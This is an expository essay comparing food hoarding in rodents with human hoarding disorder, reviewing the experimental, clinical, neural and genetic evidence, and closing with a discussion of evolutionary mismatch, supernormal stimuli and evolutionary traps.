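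If rats hoard as a provision against shortage, a recent shortage should matter more than current hunger, because it is a better sign of how much food will be available in the coming weeks. Cold should also matter, because outdoors it usually comes with scarcity. In one experiment, rats spent the winter in an unheated attic, where the temperature ranged from 8 to 34 °C, and they hoarded more as it fell. But rats also need more food when they are cold, so this result is consistent with a response to either current or expected need.

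Wolfe's 1939 experiment seems to give the most dramatic evidence that need controls hoarding. Rats whose pellets he supplemented with milk, lettuce and cod liver oil hoarded an average of 0.9 pellets, while rats on plain pellets hoarded 47.6. But Bentley points out that the rats on plain pellets received only enough to maintain their weight. Young rats should be growing, so these rats were short of food as well as on a poorer diet. Bindra later removed carbohydrates, proteins or minerals from rats' diets but let them eat as much as they liked, and found no effect on hoarding.

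Vitamin deficiency did have an effect. After 35 to 46 days without vitamin B, rats chose normal pellets over pellets lacking the vitamin more often than they had before. When they returned to a normal diet, all 12 hoarded fewer of the normal pellets. A lack of vitamin D produced a similar preference after 40 days but not after 29. Thirsty rats will hoard balls of wet cotton. When experimenters alternated food and water deprivation, the rats carried more of whichever they lacked, although they always hoarded food more heavily than water. These results tie hoarding to need more closely than Wolfe's do, because the rats changed what they carried as well as how much.

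A full stomach doesn't seem to stop rats from hoarding. Andrews-McClymont and colleagues describe experiments in which electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus, a part of the brain involved in feeding, made satiated rats hoard. Eating reduced the rats' further feeding but didn't change their hoarding. Because the stimulation was artificial, these experiments can't show that well-fed rats would hoard in ordinary life. They do suggest that any internal signal that a rat has stored enough comes from somewhere other than the stomach.

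Body weight may be one influence on hoarding. Fantino and Cabanac (1980) described the rat's hoarding as a proportional response that regulates its weight. If so, a rat should hoard more the more weight it has lost and stop as it regains the weight, whatever it has just eaten. This would explain why a rat on short rations hoards straight after a meal, but not why rats that have lost no weight hoard, so there may be other influences too.

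### Hunger early in life

If a shortage increases hoarding for some days afterwards, a shortage in infancy might increase it for life. Hunt reported in 1941, and again with three colleagues in 1947, that rats whose feeding had been frustrated when young hoarded more as adults. In 1951 Albino and Long found that frustrating rats' feeding increased hoarding in both infants and adults, but McKelvey and Marx found that early frustration had no effect. One negative result among so few experiments leaves the effect uncertain but doesn't refute it.

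Even if early hunger reliably increases hoarding in adult rats, the effect could have two explanations. If rats that go hungry in infancy also tend to go hungry as adults, learning early to keep a larger store is a sensible response to expected need. Alternatively, a rat that keeps hoarding after months of reliable food may have a stronger drive to hoard that later experience cannot reduce. Researchers could test these explanations by giving rats with and without early hunger plentiful food for a long period. If the difference in hoarding disappeared, that would suggest the hungry rats had learned to expect scarcity and then changed that expectation when food became plentiful. Answering the same question about people would require separate evidence.

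Porter and colleagues compared seven groups of rats, from just after weaning to 328 days old, and found that hoarding rose with the logarithm of age, so ageing from 40 to 80 days would add as many pellets as ageing from 160 to 320. Older rats may have had more practice at handling pellets. They may also have lost more meals to their cage mates, in which case they hoard more because they have been hungry more often.

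### Animals that live on their stores

Rats are flexible feeders, and a laboratory rat can live its whole life without a store of food. Hamsters depend on stores far more. Stamm reports that the conditions that affect hoarding in rats affect hamsters in the same way, but that hamsters hoard more. After a fast, Syrian (golden) hamsters hoard more but don't eat more.

In *Food hoarding behaviour in the golden hamster (Mesocricetus auratus)*, Phillips, Robinson and Davey gave hamsters access to food for only a limited time. The hamsters didn't eat more at each meal, but they took significantly more food away to hoard. Those allowed to keep their hoards stayed at about the same weight as hamsters with food always available, while those not allowed to keep them lost weight rapidly.

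A hamster's hoard serves the same purpose as a bigger meal. A hamster can fill its cheek pouches much faster than it can chew and digest the same food, so when food is available only briefly, it gets more by carrying food home to eat later. It also avoids having to carry the reserve as body fat.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2011), in *Increased Feeding and Food Hoarding following Food Deprivation*, found that Brandt's voles hoard more after going without food, or eat more if they can't hoard. These voles live in the grasslands of Mongolia and northern China, don't hibernate, and store food for the winter. After 48 hours without food, voles that couldn't hoard ate 33% more than controls in the first two hours. Fasted voles that could hoard stored 140% more than controls and ate about the same amount. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a larger meal meets only a short-term need, while a store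 secures a continuing supply and keeps the food from competitors.

The groups contained only seven voles each, and Zhang and colleagues had excluded six animals from the hoarding experiment because they hoarded little or nothing. Fasting also doesn't increase hoarding in every species that hoards. Jirds, which are desert rodents, hoard a great deal in the wild, but after a fast they stop hoarding and eat more.

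A food store can also replace hibernation for a common hamster. *Torpor patterns in common hamsters with and without access to food stores* compared females that received 2,000 grams of pellets at the start of winter with others that received 20 grams a day. The experimenters removed the second group's leftovers every day so that those hamsters could not build a store. Only four of the nine hamsters with stores entered deep torpor, in which their temperature fell below 20 °C for more than a day, compared with 11 of the 12 without stores. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). The hamsters without stores also reached significantly lower temperatures during torpor and were slightly cooler even when awake.

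The hamsters without stores had enough to eat but no reserve. They usually left some of their 20 grams of food, and both groups gained more than a fifth of their body weight over the winter. Torpor saves energy, but it may weaken the immune system and impair memory, so a hamster with a good store can stay warm and avoid these effects. The response seems to depend on expected need when current need is already met.

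The experiment ran from late December to 9 April, about 107 days, so the 2,000 grams came to less than 19 grams a day, slightly less than the other group's daily portion. The hamsters with food left at the end had roughly what a cautious animal should have after an ordinary winter. But the experimenters chose how much food to supply, so we can't tell from the leftovers when a hamster would have stopped gathering on its own.

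### Large hoarders and small ones

Animals in the same conditions can hoard very different amounts. In *An effort toward molecular biology of food deprivation induced food hoarding*, Nikray, Karimi and colleagues (2018) deprived male mice of food during the day and gave each one access to 100 grams of pellets overnight. The group that hoarded the most took an average of 37.35 grams into their boxes, more than one and a half times their own weight, while the group that hoarded the least took 1.20 grams. The two groups weighed almost the same before the test, at 23.9 and 22.8 grams.

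Nikray and colleagues put mice that hoarded more than 20 grams in one group and those that hoarded less than 5 grams in the other, so a large gap between the averages was inevitable. The lack of a significant correlation between body weight and hoarding across the mice they screened is more informative. It counts against the simplest version of the idea that light animals hoard more, but it doesn't directly test Fantino and Cabanac's account, because a mouse that weighs 23 grams may have lost 4 grams or none, and only its earlier weight would show which.

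Some of the variation is inherited. Stamm compared highly inbred strains of rats and found that black hooded rats hoarded a median of 47 pellets per trial, while Irish rats hoarded 7. Half the hooded rats had started hoarding by the fourth day, and half the Irish rats by the twelfth. When Stamm later crossed high and low hoarders, the offspring hoarded about as much as their high-hoarding parents. He proposed that a single dominant gene was responsible, but he didn't test whether several genes could produce the same result.

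Two strains that live in identical cages on identical rations presumably have similar needs, so a sevenfold difference in hoarding must come largely from the animals. Stamm also found that after a break each rat resumed hoarding at roughly its own earlier level. But the hooded rats may store more at every level of need, so the difference doesn't show that their drive ignores need. A better test is whether a heavy hoarder cuts back when food becomes plentiful.

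### Dopamine

Dopamine, a brain chemical with a large role in motivation and reward, is necessary for normal hoarding in rats. When researchers damaged the dopamine cells of the ventral tegmental area, a region of the midbrain, rats stopped hoarding. They started again after receiving levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine. Haloperidol, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, also disrupts hoarding. These experiments are good evidence that losing dopamine caused the rats to stop hoarding, since replacing it restored the behavior. They don't show as clearly that the brain has a special system for hoarding, because a rat with little dopamine may be less willing to make any kind of effort.

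Zhang and colleagues looked for the same system in their voles. Two hours of hoarding after a fast raised the proportion of dopamine cells that were active in the ventral tegmental area. In a separate part of the experiment, fasting alone did not raise it, but two hours of eating did. More of these cells were therefore active when the voles got food again, whether they ate it or stored it. Because Zhang and colleagues measured brain activity after the behaviour and did not alter that activity, they could not tell whether the dopamine cells drove the hoarding or responded to it.

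More dopamine signalling doesn't always increase hoarding. In *Assessment of Repetitive and Compulsive Behaviors Induced by Pramipexole in Rats*, Decourt, Balado and colleagues (2022) gave rats pramipexole, a drug that imitates dopamine at some of its receptors. Doctors prescribe it for Parkinson's disease, and some patients on such drugs develop compulsive behaviour, including hoarding. The rats could carry 24 pellets from one side of an open box to a home cage on the other. After ten days of pramipexole, healthy rats collected 63% fewer pellets than before. Rats with damage to another group of dopamine cells, similar to the damage in Parkinson's disease, collected 53% fewer. Both groups spent much more time handling the pellets.

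Decourt and colleagues compare this to punding, the repetitive and purposeless handling of objects that some patients develop. All the rats in the hoarding experiment received the drug, so their behaviour was compared with their own earlier behaviour. Hoarding scores can decline over time anyway, as Stamm observed, but that wouldn't explain why the rats handled the pellets so much more. The drug seems to have strengthened one step of the sequence and weakened the next, so the rats acquired less. Amphetamine, which increases dopamine release, also affected rats' hoarding unevenly, increasing it at small doses and abolishing it at large ones.

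### What the cage changed

In the standard experiment, the experimenter empties the animal's store every day, so the animal never keeps a full one. Suppose a rat carries pellets until it has 60 at home. If the experimenter leaves them there and feeds the rat separately, it will carry 60 on the first day and none for the next 29. If the experimenter empties the cage after each day's session, the same rat will carry 60 a day, or 1,800 in 30 days. Someone who saw only the total would think the rat was insatiable, although it never had more than 60 pellets at a time.

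The bin also never runs out, and carrying pellets takes almost no effort. At seven seconds a trip, a rat can fetch 120 pellets in 14 minutes, along a short alley with no predators. Dry pellets don't rot overnight. In the wild, scarce food, longer trips and predators would each help to end the gathering. If having too little food might be harmful and fetching an extra pellet takes only seven seconds, a large store is a reasonable precaution, at least for an animal that can't know its keeper will feed it tomorrow.

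How easily rats could replace pellets may also explain an odd result from the 1940s. Miller and Postman let rats that had grown up together hoard at the same time from a central bin. Some rats preferred to take pellets from other rats' cages, and the owners didn't resist. Miller and Postman concluded that the rats' goal was the activity of hoarding and that having the store didn't matter to them. But the owners could replace a stolen pellet in a few seconds, and fighting over it would have risked a bite. The conclusion would be more convincing if the owners had also let thieves take food that the owners could not replace.

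Hoarding is harder to justify when the hoard is emptied every day. The emptying resembles theft, and an animal that loses food to thieves should normally gather more to make up the loss. But if thieves take everything before the animal can eat any of it, the best amount to store is zero. Rats in the standard experiment keep hoarding for a long time even though the whole pile regularly disappears. They may never have needed a way to respond to such complete theft, because few wild animals lose every item every day.

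This can harm an animal, as Phillips and colleagues found with hamsters. The hamsters that lost their hoards would have done better to spend their limited time eating, but they ate no more at each meal and rapidly lost weight. Perhaps they could not have eaten more, since digestion limits the size of a meal. If they could have, they were following a rule that works only if nobody takes the store. This is the strongest case here of hoarding that continued when it no longer served the animal's needs, though the food was as valuable to the hamsters as ever.

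### When the food itself is useless

Some of the rat experiments come close to a devaluation test. Stamm describes one in which experimenters mixed the pellets with wooden blocks that looked and smelled like them. The rats refused to hoard the blocks and hoarded nothing when the bin contained only blocks, so a full bin and the chance to carry things home were not enough to trigger hoarding. But the blocks had never been food, so this shows that rats distinguish useful items from useless ones, which is easier than giving up an item that used to be useful.

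Other rats have hoarded objects they could not eat. Andrews-McClymont and colleagues report that only females did so in Licklider and Licklider's *Observations on the hoarding behavior of rats* (1950) and in a later experiment by Herberg, Pye and Blundell. In the later experiment, males hoarded only when they were short of nutrition, while females hoarded without any deprivation, especially when they were in oestrus. Rats can use inedible objects for other purposes, such as gnawing or building a nest, so the females' hoarding does not necessarily show a drive that has separated from need. An experimenter would have to show that the rats did nothing with the objects before calling the hoarding useless.

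A constant supply of food is a better test, because it reduces the value of a store both now and later. When experimenters kept a pile of pellets in the rats' cages at all times, hoarding continued for several days and then dropped sharply. The delay makes sense, because after weeks on short rations, a few days of plenty are weak evidence that the shortage is over. When they restored the short rations, the rats immediately went back to hoarding heavily. This is what we would expect if rats adjust their stores to the risk of shortage.

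Stamm's Irish rats had almost stopped hoarding by the fifth day, but the hooded rats were still carrying some pellets after 16 days with a pile of food beside them. By then they had little to gain from more. The remaining hoarding could be a habit or an independent drive, or the hooded rats could need more time to learn that a shortage was unlikely. A longer test would help to decide between these explanations, since hoarding that depends on the risk of shortage should eventually approach zero, while a habit or an independent drive could level off above zero.

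None of these experiments made the pellets worthless to the rats. An experimenter could do so by giving rats an aversion to the pellets in a different room before returning them to the alley. But a rat has to pick up a pellet to hoard it, and the taste might put it off at once, so it would be learning during the test. The experimenter would therefore have to measure what the rat does before it touches the food, such as how quickly it runs to the bin or how hard it will push to open a door on the way. If a rat with a full store of good food at home pushed just as hard for pellets it would no longer eat, its drive to hoard would no longer depend on need.

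## Hoarding disorder in people

Psychiatrists diagnose hoarding disorder mainly by a person's difficulty throwing things away, whereas researchers studying hoarding in rats count what the animal brings home. A room can fill up because someone acquires too much or because they discard too little, so the diagnosis alone doesn't show that a person has an unusually strong drive to acquire.

### The diagnosis

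The American Psychiatric Association first listed hoarding disorder as a separate diagnosis in 2013, in the fifth edition of its manual, DSM-5. Until then, psychiatrists had mostly treated hoarding as a form of obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). The current revision, DSM-5-TR, keeps the same criteria. The person has persistent difficulty parting with possessions, whatever their actual value, because the person feels a need to save them and finds discarding them distressing. The possessions clutter the living areas so badly that the person can't use those areas properly, and the hoarding causes significant distress or impairment. A person can still meet the clutter criterion if the home is clear only because relatives or cleaners keep clearing it. The clinician must also rule out other causes, such as brain injury or dementia.

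A diagnosis of hoarding disorder depends partly on whether the person feels a need to save things. *Diogenes Syndrome* describes a patient whose possessions cluttered his home and who had persistent difficulty parting with them. But he reported no need to save them and no distress at discarding them, so his doctors looked for another explanation.

In DSM-5, excessive acquisition is a specifier rather than a criterion, meaning a label that the clinician adds when the person also buys, collects or steals things that they don't need or have no room for. The World Health Organization's ICD-11 gives acquisition more weight, because it attributes the clutter both to amassing things and to difficulty discarding them. However, amassing can be passive, such as letting junk mail pile up, so a person can meet the ICD-11 description without seeking anything out.

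*Prevalence of hoarding disorder* (Postlethwaite, Kellett and Mataix-Cols, 2019) combined 11 studies of about 53,000 people and estimated that 2.5% of working-age adults have the disorder (95% confidence interval 1.7% to 3.6%). Men and women had similar rates. Estimates from the individual studies ranged from 0.8% to 6%, varying much more than chance would explain.

Most of these studies relied on questionnaires, which can easily inflate the figure for an uncommon condition. Suppose 20 people in 1,000 have the disorder, and a questionnaire identifies all of them but also wrongly identifies 1% of the other 980. It would find about 30 cases, which is about 50% too many. The only study in the pool that applied the DSM-5 criteria and inspected people's homes gave an estimate of about 1.5%. Home visits may miss cases, though, because someone who fears eviction or can't get through the clutter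 to the door may not answer it.

### Acquiring too much or discarding too little

Clutter grows whenever more things enter a home than leave it. Suppose a household brings in 20 items a week and discards 20. It will gain 260 items a year if it starts discarding only 15 a week, or if it starts bringing in 25. A visitor who saw only the rooms couldn't tell whether the household had started acquiring more or discarding less.

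A hamster eats the food it stores, but old newspapers and spare jars stay in a house until someone decides to remove them. A person with an ordinary drive to acquire could therefore fill a house over many years if they had enough difficulty throwing things away. *A Case of Coexisting Depression and Hoarding Disorder* describes the typical patient in roughly this way, as someone who accumulates things passively rather than intentionally.

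Most patients also acquire excessively, though. In *Psychiatric comorbidities in hoarding disorder*, a study of 68 people with the disorder, 52 of the 58 with a recorded rating (90%) acquired excessively. The proportion was lower among the Swedish 15-year-old twins in *Prevalence, Comorbidity and Heritability of Hoarding Symptoms in Adolescence*, where 30 of the 79 with clinically significant symptoms (38%) did.

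Severity may explain part of the gap. The 68 patients averaged 61.5 on the Saving Inventory-Revised, a questionnaire on which a score of 40 or more indicates a clinical problem (*Exploring experiences of forced clearances in people with hoarding difficulties*). In several studies cited in *Temporal Discounting of Money and Face Masks During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, people who acquired excessively had more severe hoarding problems overall. Teenagers also have less money than adults, and their parents can refuse to give them more space.

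The order in which symptoms appear might help to separate excessive acquiring from difficulty discarding. Zaboski, Merritt and colleagues (2019) pooled 25 studies and found that hoarding symptoms begin at an average age of 16.7. Andrews-McClymont and colleagues report that clutter and difficulty discarding start at similar ages, while excessive acquiring generally starts later. If so, excessive acquiring can't be what first makes it hard for people to discard things. But a teenager's strong urge to buy things may go unnoticed until they earn money to spend.

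Most adults whom clinicians see for hoarding seem both to acquire too much and to have difficulty discarding things. All of them have difficulty discarding, partly because the diagnosis requires it. Someone who bought far too much but found it easy to throw things away would not receive this diagnosis.

### The cognitive-behavioural model

In 1996, the psychologists Randy Frost and Tamara Hartl proposed the most widely used explanation of hoarding. *Hoarding Disorder and Diogenes Syndrome* summarises their model, in which hoarding results from difficulties in processing information, problems with emotional attachment, mistaken beliefs about possessions, and avoidance.

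Most people deciding what to do with 200 old newspapers would treat them as a single category and make one decision. People with hoarding disorder tend to draw their categories narrowly, so each newspaper seems one of a kind and needs its own decision. If each decision takes two minutes, a person with the disorder would need nearly seven hours to get through the stack, and may also find it hard to concentrate for that long.

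A woman with hoarding disorder may keep some newspapers because they remind her of people she loves, and throwing one away can feel like losing part of the person. *Conferring humanness* (Timpano and Shaw, 2013) describes this strong attachment to possessions as a part of the model of hoarding that psychologists still understand poorly. The woman may keep other newspapers because she believes they contain information she will need, so discarding those can also feel like a serious loss.

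Avoidance keeps the stack in place. When she puts a newspaper back, the distress of deciding ends at once, and the relief makes her more likely to put the next one back too. She also never finds out whether she would have missed the newspaper. The model can therefore explain how the stack grows even if she has no strong desire for more newspapers. It can probably explain some acquiring too, since leaving a free item behind means giving up something that might be useful.

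The evidence for the first part of the model is mixed. Andrews-McClymont and colleagues cite studies in which people with hoarding problems were slower, less attentive and worse at categorising and making decisions. Other studies found no impairment on standard tests of planning and mental flexibility. In *Psychiatric comorbidities in hoarding disorder*, 29% of the patients had attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, which is a large proportion but still a minority.

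Treatment results don't settle the question either. Cognitive-behavioural therapy (CBT), the usual psychological treatment, generally helped people with hoarding symptoms less than it helped other people with OCD. Andrews-McClymont and colleagues point out that the theory behind CBT could be wrong, or it could be right and the problems it describes could be hard to change. *Decluttering Minds*, a more recent meta-analysis by O'Brien and Laws, also covers newer psychological treatments. Several studies have found that the antidepressants doctors commonly prescribe for OCD don't work for hoarding.

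### Keeping things for later

People with hoarding disorder often say they keep things because they might need them. Expected need is also the best explanation for a hamster's larder. Others with the disorder say that an item is beautiful or that they are attached to it.

A person can have a good reason to keep each item and still end up with too many. Suppose a spare jar has a 1% chance of being useful this year, and a replacement would cost £2. Keeping the jar is worth 2p on average, and it takes up almost no room. A thousand such jars are worth £20 a year, but they may leave their owner unable to cook in the kitchen. The inconvenience of each extra jar rises steeply as a room fills, so somebody who judges each jar separately will never notice when to stop. Clutter also makes a jar harder to find when it is needed, which lowers the value of keeping it.

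Someone who feels distress at the thought of discarding a jar may look for a reason to keep it and decide that they might need it later. A researcher could test whether expected need is the real reason by promising to replace any discarded item, free and within a day, if the person ever needed it. A person who trusted this promise would have little practical reason to keep the jar. If they still couldn't discard it, attachment or avoidance would be a better explanation than expected need.

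The diagnostic criteria for hoarding disorder don't provide a devaluation test, which would require the owner to agree that an item was useless. The criteria require difficulty discarding things regardless of their actual value, and a newspaper that a clinician considers worthless may still seem useful to its owner.

Most people are somewhat reluctant to give up what they own, and they want more money to part with an object than they would have paid to get it, which is called the endowment effect. Liu, Vickers and colleagues (2023), in *Neural correlates of overvaluation and the effort to save possessions*, argue that this reluctance shares features with the difficulty discarding things in hoarding disorder. They studied both with a task in which 31 people decorated pretzels and then responded to their own pretzels and other people's. If the two are related, hoarding disorder could be the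 extreme end of a common tendency.

### What happens in the brain

In 2012, David Tolin and colleagues scanned the brains of 43 people with hoarding disorder, 31 with OCD and 33 healthy volunteers as they decided whether to keep or discard pieces of junk mail. According to NIH, the US medical research agency, participants had six seconds for each decision. Some of the mail belonged to the participant and some to another person. The decisions were real, and participants later watched the discarded items go into a shredder.

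The people with hoarding disorder kept more of their own mail than the other groups. According to NIMH's *Brain hubs boil when hoarders face pitching their own stuff*, two brain regions, the anterior cingulate cortex and the insula, were unusually active in this group when they were deciding whether to keep their own mail, but less active than in the other groups when the mail belonged to someone else. The differences were larger in people with more severe hoarding and in those who felt more indecisive.

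In people with hoarding disorder, the brain's response to junk mail therefore depended on whether they owned it, which fits difficulty discarding possessions better than a craving for paper. The scans can't show whether the unusual activity caused this difficulty or resulted from it. The experiment also didn't offer participants anything new to acquire.

Brain injuries give better evidence about causes, because researchers know the damage came before the hoarding. Anderson, Damasio and Damasio (2005), in *A neural basis for collecting behaviour in humans*, studied 86 patients with damage to specific parts of the brain, none of whom had collected abnormally before the damage. A close relative of each patient completed a questionnaire about the patient's collecting. Thirteen patients had begun to accumulate large amounts of useless objects, and they continued despite obvious harm and other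 people's attempts to stop them.

All 13 patients had damage to the mesial frontal region, near the midline at the front of the brain. Most of the deeper structures that drive hoarding in rodents were intact. Anderson and colleagues concluded that these deeper structures produce a tendency to acquire things, and that the mesial frontal region normally adjusts this tendency to the circumstances. On this account, the patients' drive to acquire was ordinary, but the damage had impaired part of what usually stops it.

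The 13 patients who collected objects did as well as the others on tests of memory and planning, so general confusion doesn't explain their behavior. Their collecting may still be a poor guide to hoarding disorder, because similar behavior could have a different cause. The DSM criteria exclude hoarding that results from brain injury, and most people with the disorder have had symptoms since they were young.

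### Genes, trauma and deprivation

Hoarding runs in families, and twin studies suggest that genes are part of the reason. The largest genetic study here, *Meta-analysis of genome-wide association studies of hoarding symptoms in 27,651 individuals*, pooled seven groups of people from several countries. In the twin groups, genetic differences accounted for between 26% and 48% of the variation in hoarding symptoms. In one group of unrelated people, the common genetic variants the researchers measured accounted for 11%.

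No single genetic variant had a statistically significant effect. Many variants probably have small effects that even a study of this size could miss. People with a higher genetic risk of schizophrenia or autism tended to have more hoarding symptoms, but the study found no such association for the genetic risk of OCD. This supports the decision to separate hoarding disorder from OCD, although the study measured symptoms that people or their parents reported rather than diagnosed cases.

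Stressful events may also contribute. *Diagnostic progression to hoarding disorder* followed 45 adolescents with hoarding symptoms. Of the 28 whose symptoms persisted, 57% had experienced stressful life events, compared with 24% of the 17 whose symptoms went away. But the first group also had more severe symptoms at the start and were far more likely to have another psychiatric disorder, so stress may not be why their symptoms persisted. *A systematic review and realist synthesis on toilet paper hoarding* cites research linking trauma to worse clutter but not to more acquiring or more difficulty discarding. Perhaps trauma makes some people less able to keep their homes in order but doesn't change how much they want to own.

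There is only weak evidence that people who grew up with too little later keep too much, as some of Hunt's underfed rats did. In 2011, Landau and colleagues reported that people with hoarding disorder had experienced more traumatic events than comparison groups but no more material deprivation.

*Understanding hoarding behaviours in the context of homelessness* found that people with both hoarding problems and experience of homelessness reported more early deprivation than people with hoarding disorder alone or people who had only been homeless. The last two groups didn't differ. If childhood poverty were a major cause of hoarding disorder, people with hoarding disorder alone should probably have reported more deprivation than they did. But homeless people may have had unusually poor childhoods, which would make them a demanding comparison group. All these reports also depend on adults' memories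 of childhood.

### Whether human and rodent hoarding have a common origin

Andrews-McClymont and colleagues reviewed the evidence on rats, birds and primates and found rats the most promising model for hoarding disorder. Rats and people both tend to keep their hoards in one place and hoard more as they age, and in both species some of the variation in hoarding is inherited. Damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory, increased hoarding in food-deprived rats and has been found in some people who hoard. Drugs that block dopamine reduce hoarding in rats and seem to have done so in a few patients.

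One objection to comparing animal hoarding with hoarding disorder is that rats store food, while people with the disorder mostly keep things they can't eat. Andrews-McClymont and colleagues reply that some animals also hoard inedible objects. Scrub-jays do this when they have no food to store, and one group of researchers claims that wild rats prefer inedible and often shiny objects to food. These cases make the difference smaller, but they don't show that animals keep objects for the same reasons people do. Young crows and their relatives, for example, may store objects as play.

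The evidence from the prefrontal cortex is weaker than the review suggests, because damage to roughly the same region reduces hoarding in rats but seems to release collecting in people. The collectors in Anderson's study had damage to the mesial frontal region, which overlaps with the medial prefrontal cortex. Andrews-McClymont and colleagues mistakenly describe them as having more activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, which would match the finding that rats hoard less after damage there.

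A study of mice has the same difficulty. *Glutamatergic neurons and GABAergic neurons of medial prefrontal cortex control hoarding-like behavior* reports that neurons in this region were overactive in mice that hoarded food after a fast, and it treats these mice as a model of hoarding disorder. The finding agrees with the rat experiments. But storing food after a fast is a healthy response to shortage, so the study may explain how the brain controls useful food storage but not why people with hoarding disorder can't discard broken possessions.

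Rodent experiments also leave out difficulty discarding possessions, the central symptom of hoarding disorder, because the animal never has to decide whether to throw anything away. The human behaviour most like a hamster storing food is probably keeping a full freezer, and some biologists describe ordinary food storage at home as hoarding.

Even a close match between rodent and human hoarding wouldn't establish a common origin. Biologists distinguish analogy, in which two traits work in similar ways, from homology, in which two species inherited a trait from a common ancestor. Andrews-McClymont and colleagues looked only for analogy because they found little evidence of homology. They called the rat model promising but preliminary and concluded that the cognitive-behavioural model still explains human hoarding best. People and rodents may well share some of the brain systems that make things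 worth acquiring, but that is a much weaker claim than saying that hoarding disorder is the same drive that makes rodents store food.

### Whether cheap goods caused the disorder

For most of history, people owned few things and replacing them took a lot of work, so it often made sense to keep a broken tool or a scrap of cloth. Hoarding disorder is arguably what happens when people with this old habit can suddenly get more than their homes will hold.

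Cheap goods probably make the disorder worse, since people can only fill their homes with things they can get. But cheap goods can't be a sufficient cause, because an estimated 2.5% of adults in rich countries have the disorder, while most of the rest can get the same things. The twin studies suggest that inherited differences partly explain why some people develop it and others don't.

Cheap goods could still matter, because heritability in those studies concerns differences between people in similar surroundings. In a hypothetical village where everyone owned 50 things, a villager who could never throw anything away might seem merely thrifty. If cheap goods then reached everyone, that villager's house would fill up while the neighbours' houses stayed usable. Genes would explain most of the difference between the houses, even though none would have filled up without the goods.

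*Personality, mental health and demographic correlates of hoarding behaviours* found pathological hoarding in 2.5% of a midlife community sample and linked it to unemployment and lower income. If access to goods were the main influence, richer people might be expected to have the problem more often. But poorer people have more reason to keep things they couldn't afford to replace, and usually have less space to keep them in. Hoarding disorder can also make it harder to hold a job, so low income may be a result of the disorder.

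*Hoarding disorder* (Morein-Zamir and Ahluwalia, 2023) reports that the disorder occurs across the world. To find out how much cheap goods affect its prevalence, researchers would need to use the same interviews and home visits in places where goods are scarce and places where they are plentiful. The pooled prevalence studies can't provide this comparison, because nearly all of them took place in rich Western countries. They were also published between 2009 and 2017, which is too short a period to show whether the disorder became more common as goods became cheaper.

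## Evolutionary mismatch and how to test for it

The idea that an old habit of thrift leads to cluttered houses when goods are cheap is a claim of evolutionary mismatch. Such claims are easy to invent, because almost any unwelcome behaviour might have been useful in a past that nobody observed. Researchers can still test them if they define mismatch precisely enough to rule some cases out.

### Two definitions

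Lloyd, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It*, define a mismatch as a negative consequence of placing a trait (T) that evolved in one environment (E1) into another (E2). To support a claim of mismatch well, researchers need to name the population, show that T existed in E1, show that T does harm in E2 that it did not do in E1, and explain how T causes the harm. The harm can be to reproduction or welfare, so a disease of old age can count even if it hardly affects how many children people have.

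On this definition, T need not have been useful in E1. Birds on remote islands often lose their fear of mammals. Fearlessness may have left them more time for other activities, or it may have built up through mutations that did no harm, much as cave animals lose their eyesight. Either way, it becomes deadly when mammalian predators arrive. Anyone who claims that T was an adaptation in E1, as most people do when discussing hunting or hoarding, must also show that it improved survival or reproduction there.

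*The evolutionary mismatch hypothesis* (Li, Van Vugt and Colarelli, 2018) describes an adaptation as a mechanism that takes in certain cues, applies a decision rule and produces behaviour. A mismatch arises when the environment changes faster than the mechanism can evolve. To make a case for a mismatch, researchers must specify what the mechanism is for, what its rule is, which cues it evolved to respond to and which behaviour it evolved to produce. Then they must show either that the cues have changed or that the same behaviour now has different consequences. Cues can become stronger or more numerous, disappear, or be replaced by imitations.

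A simple example of evolutionary mismatch is the rule "eat the sweetest-tasting things". Following it gave people energy and nutrients when the sweetest things were fruit, yams and honey, but now it leads them to soft drinks and candy.

The two definitions differ on whether mismatch must cause harm. Lloyd and colleagues require harm, but Li and colleagues consider it interesting but not necessary. They also separate harm to reproduction from harm to the individual. Contraception, for example, greatly reduces the number of children that sex produces, which is what its users want. The difference matters for surplus killing because a fox in a henhouse is clearly in an unusual situation but may lose very little by killing 20 hens instead of one.

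In Lloyd and colleagues' best-documented case, aquatic insects lay their eggs on solar panels, where the eggs die. Gábor Horváth and colleagues suspected that the insects find water by the polarised light it reflects, so they compared the light reflected by panels and by water, and gave several species a choice of surfaces. The panels were more reflective than water, and the insects preferred them. Adding white borders that did not polarise light made the panels 10 to 26 times less attractive.

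This case is unusually strong because Horváth and colleagues altered the cue they had identified, and the behaviour changed as they expected. Many claims about people rest on correlations, which can fit rival explanations equally well. For example, one hypothesis attributes postpartum depression to modern conditions such as a lack of relatives to help with a baby. Another treats it as an adaptation that reduces a mother's investment when conditions for raising a child are poor. Li and colleagues report that correlational data have supported both.

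### Supernormal stimuli, traps and disorders

A supernormal stimulus is a cue that triggers a response more strongly than the natural cue does. The Dutch ethologist Niko Tinbergen made the idea famous with experiments on birds, including oystercatchers that tried to brood an artificial egg far larger than their own. ideonexus' *Bird Feeders, Pornography, and Other Evolutionary Traps* includes a picture of a giant jewel beetle trying to mate with a beer bottle, whose colour and reflections exaggerate those of a female beetle. Supernormal stimuli also occur without human involvement, as when a cuckoo chick begs more loudly than a host bird's own chicks and the host feeds it first.

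An evolutionary trap is a bad decision that an animal makes because a cue has stopped predicting what it used to predict. *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, by Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman, introduced traps as a general category and focused on environments that people had altered suddenly. Robertson and Blumstein (2019) also attribute traps to rapid ecological change. National Geographic (2013), reporting on a review by Robertson, Rehage and Sih, describes a Cuban tree frog that tried to eat a Christmas light. Its ancestors had presumably got food by attacking small glowing things.

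Solar panels are a mismatch, a supernormal stimulus and a trap, but the three don't always occur together. An oystercatcher in an experiment may respond to a supernormal stimulus without being trapped, if the experimenter removes the false egg before it does any harm. Dark-skinned people who move to regions with little sun may make too little vitamin D, which is a mismatch but not a trap, because making vitamin D doesn't involve a choice.

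After a fox's first attack in a henhouse, the other hens are still there, so an ordinary cue such as fluttering keeps recurring. The cue is probably not a supernormal stimulus, since a fluttering hen need not excite a fox more than a fluttering gull would. The henhouse isn't obviously an evolutionary trap either, because the fox usually gets a meal. It would become one if raids on henhouses regularly got foxes shot.

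In an individual disorder, some mechanism has stopped working properly. A mismatched mechanism, by contrast, may work exactly as it evolved to and still do harm, so most healthy members of the population should have the same problem in the same surroundings.

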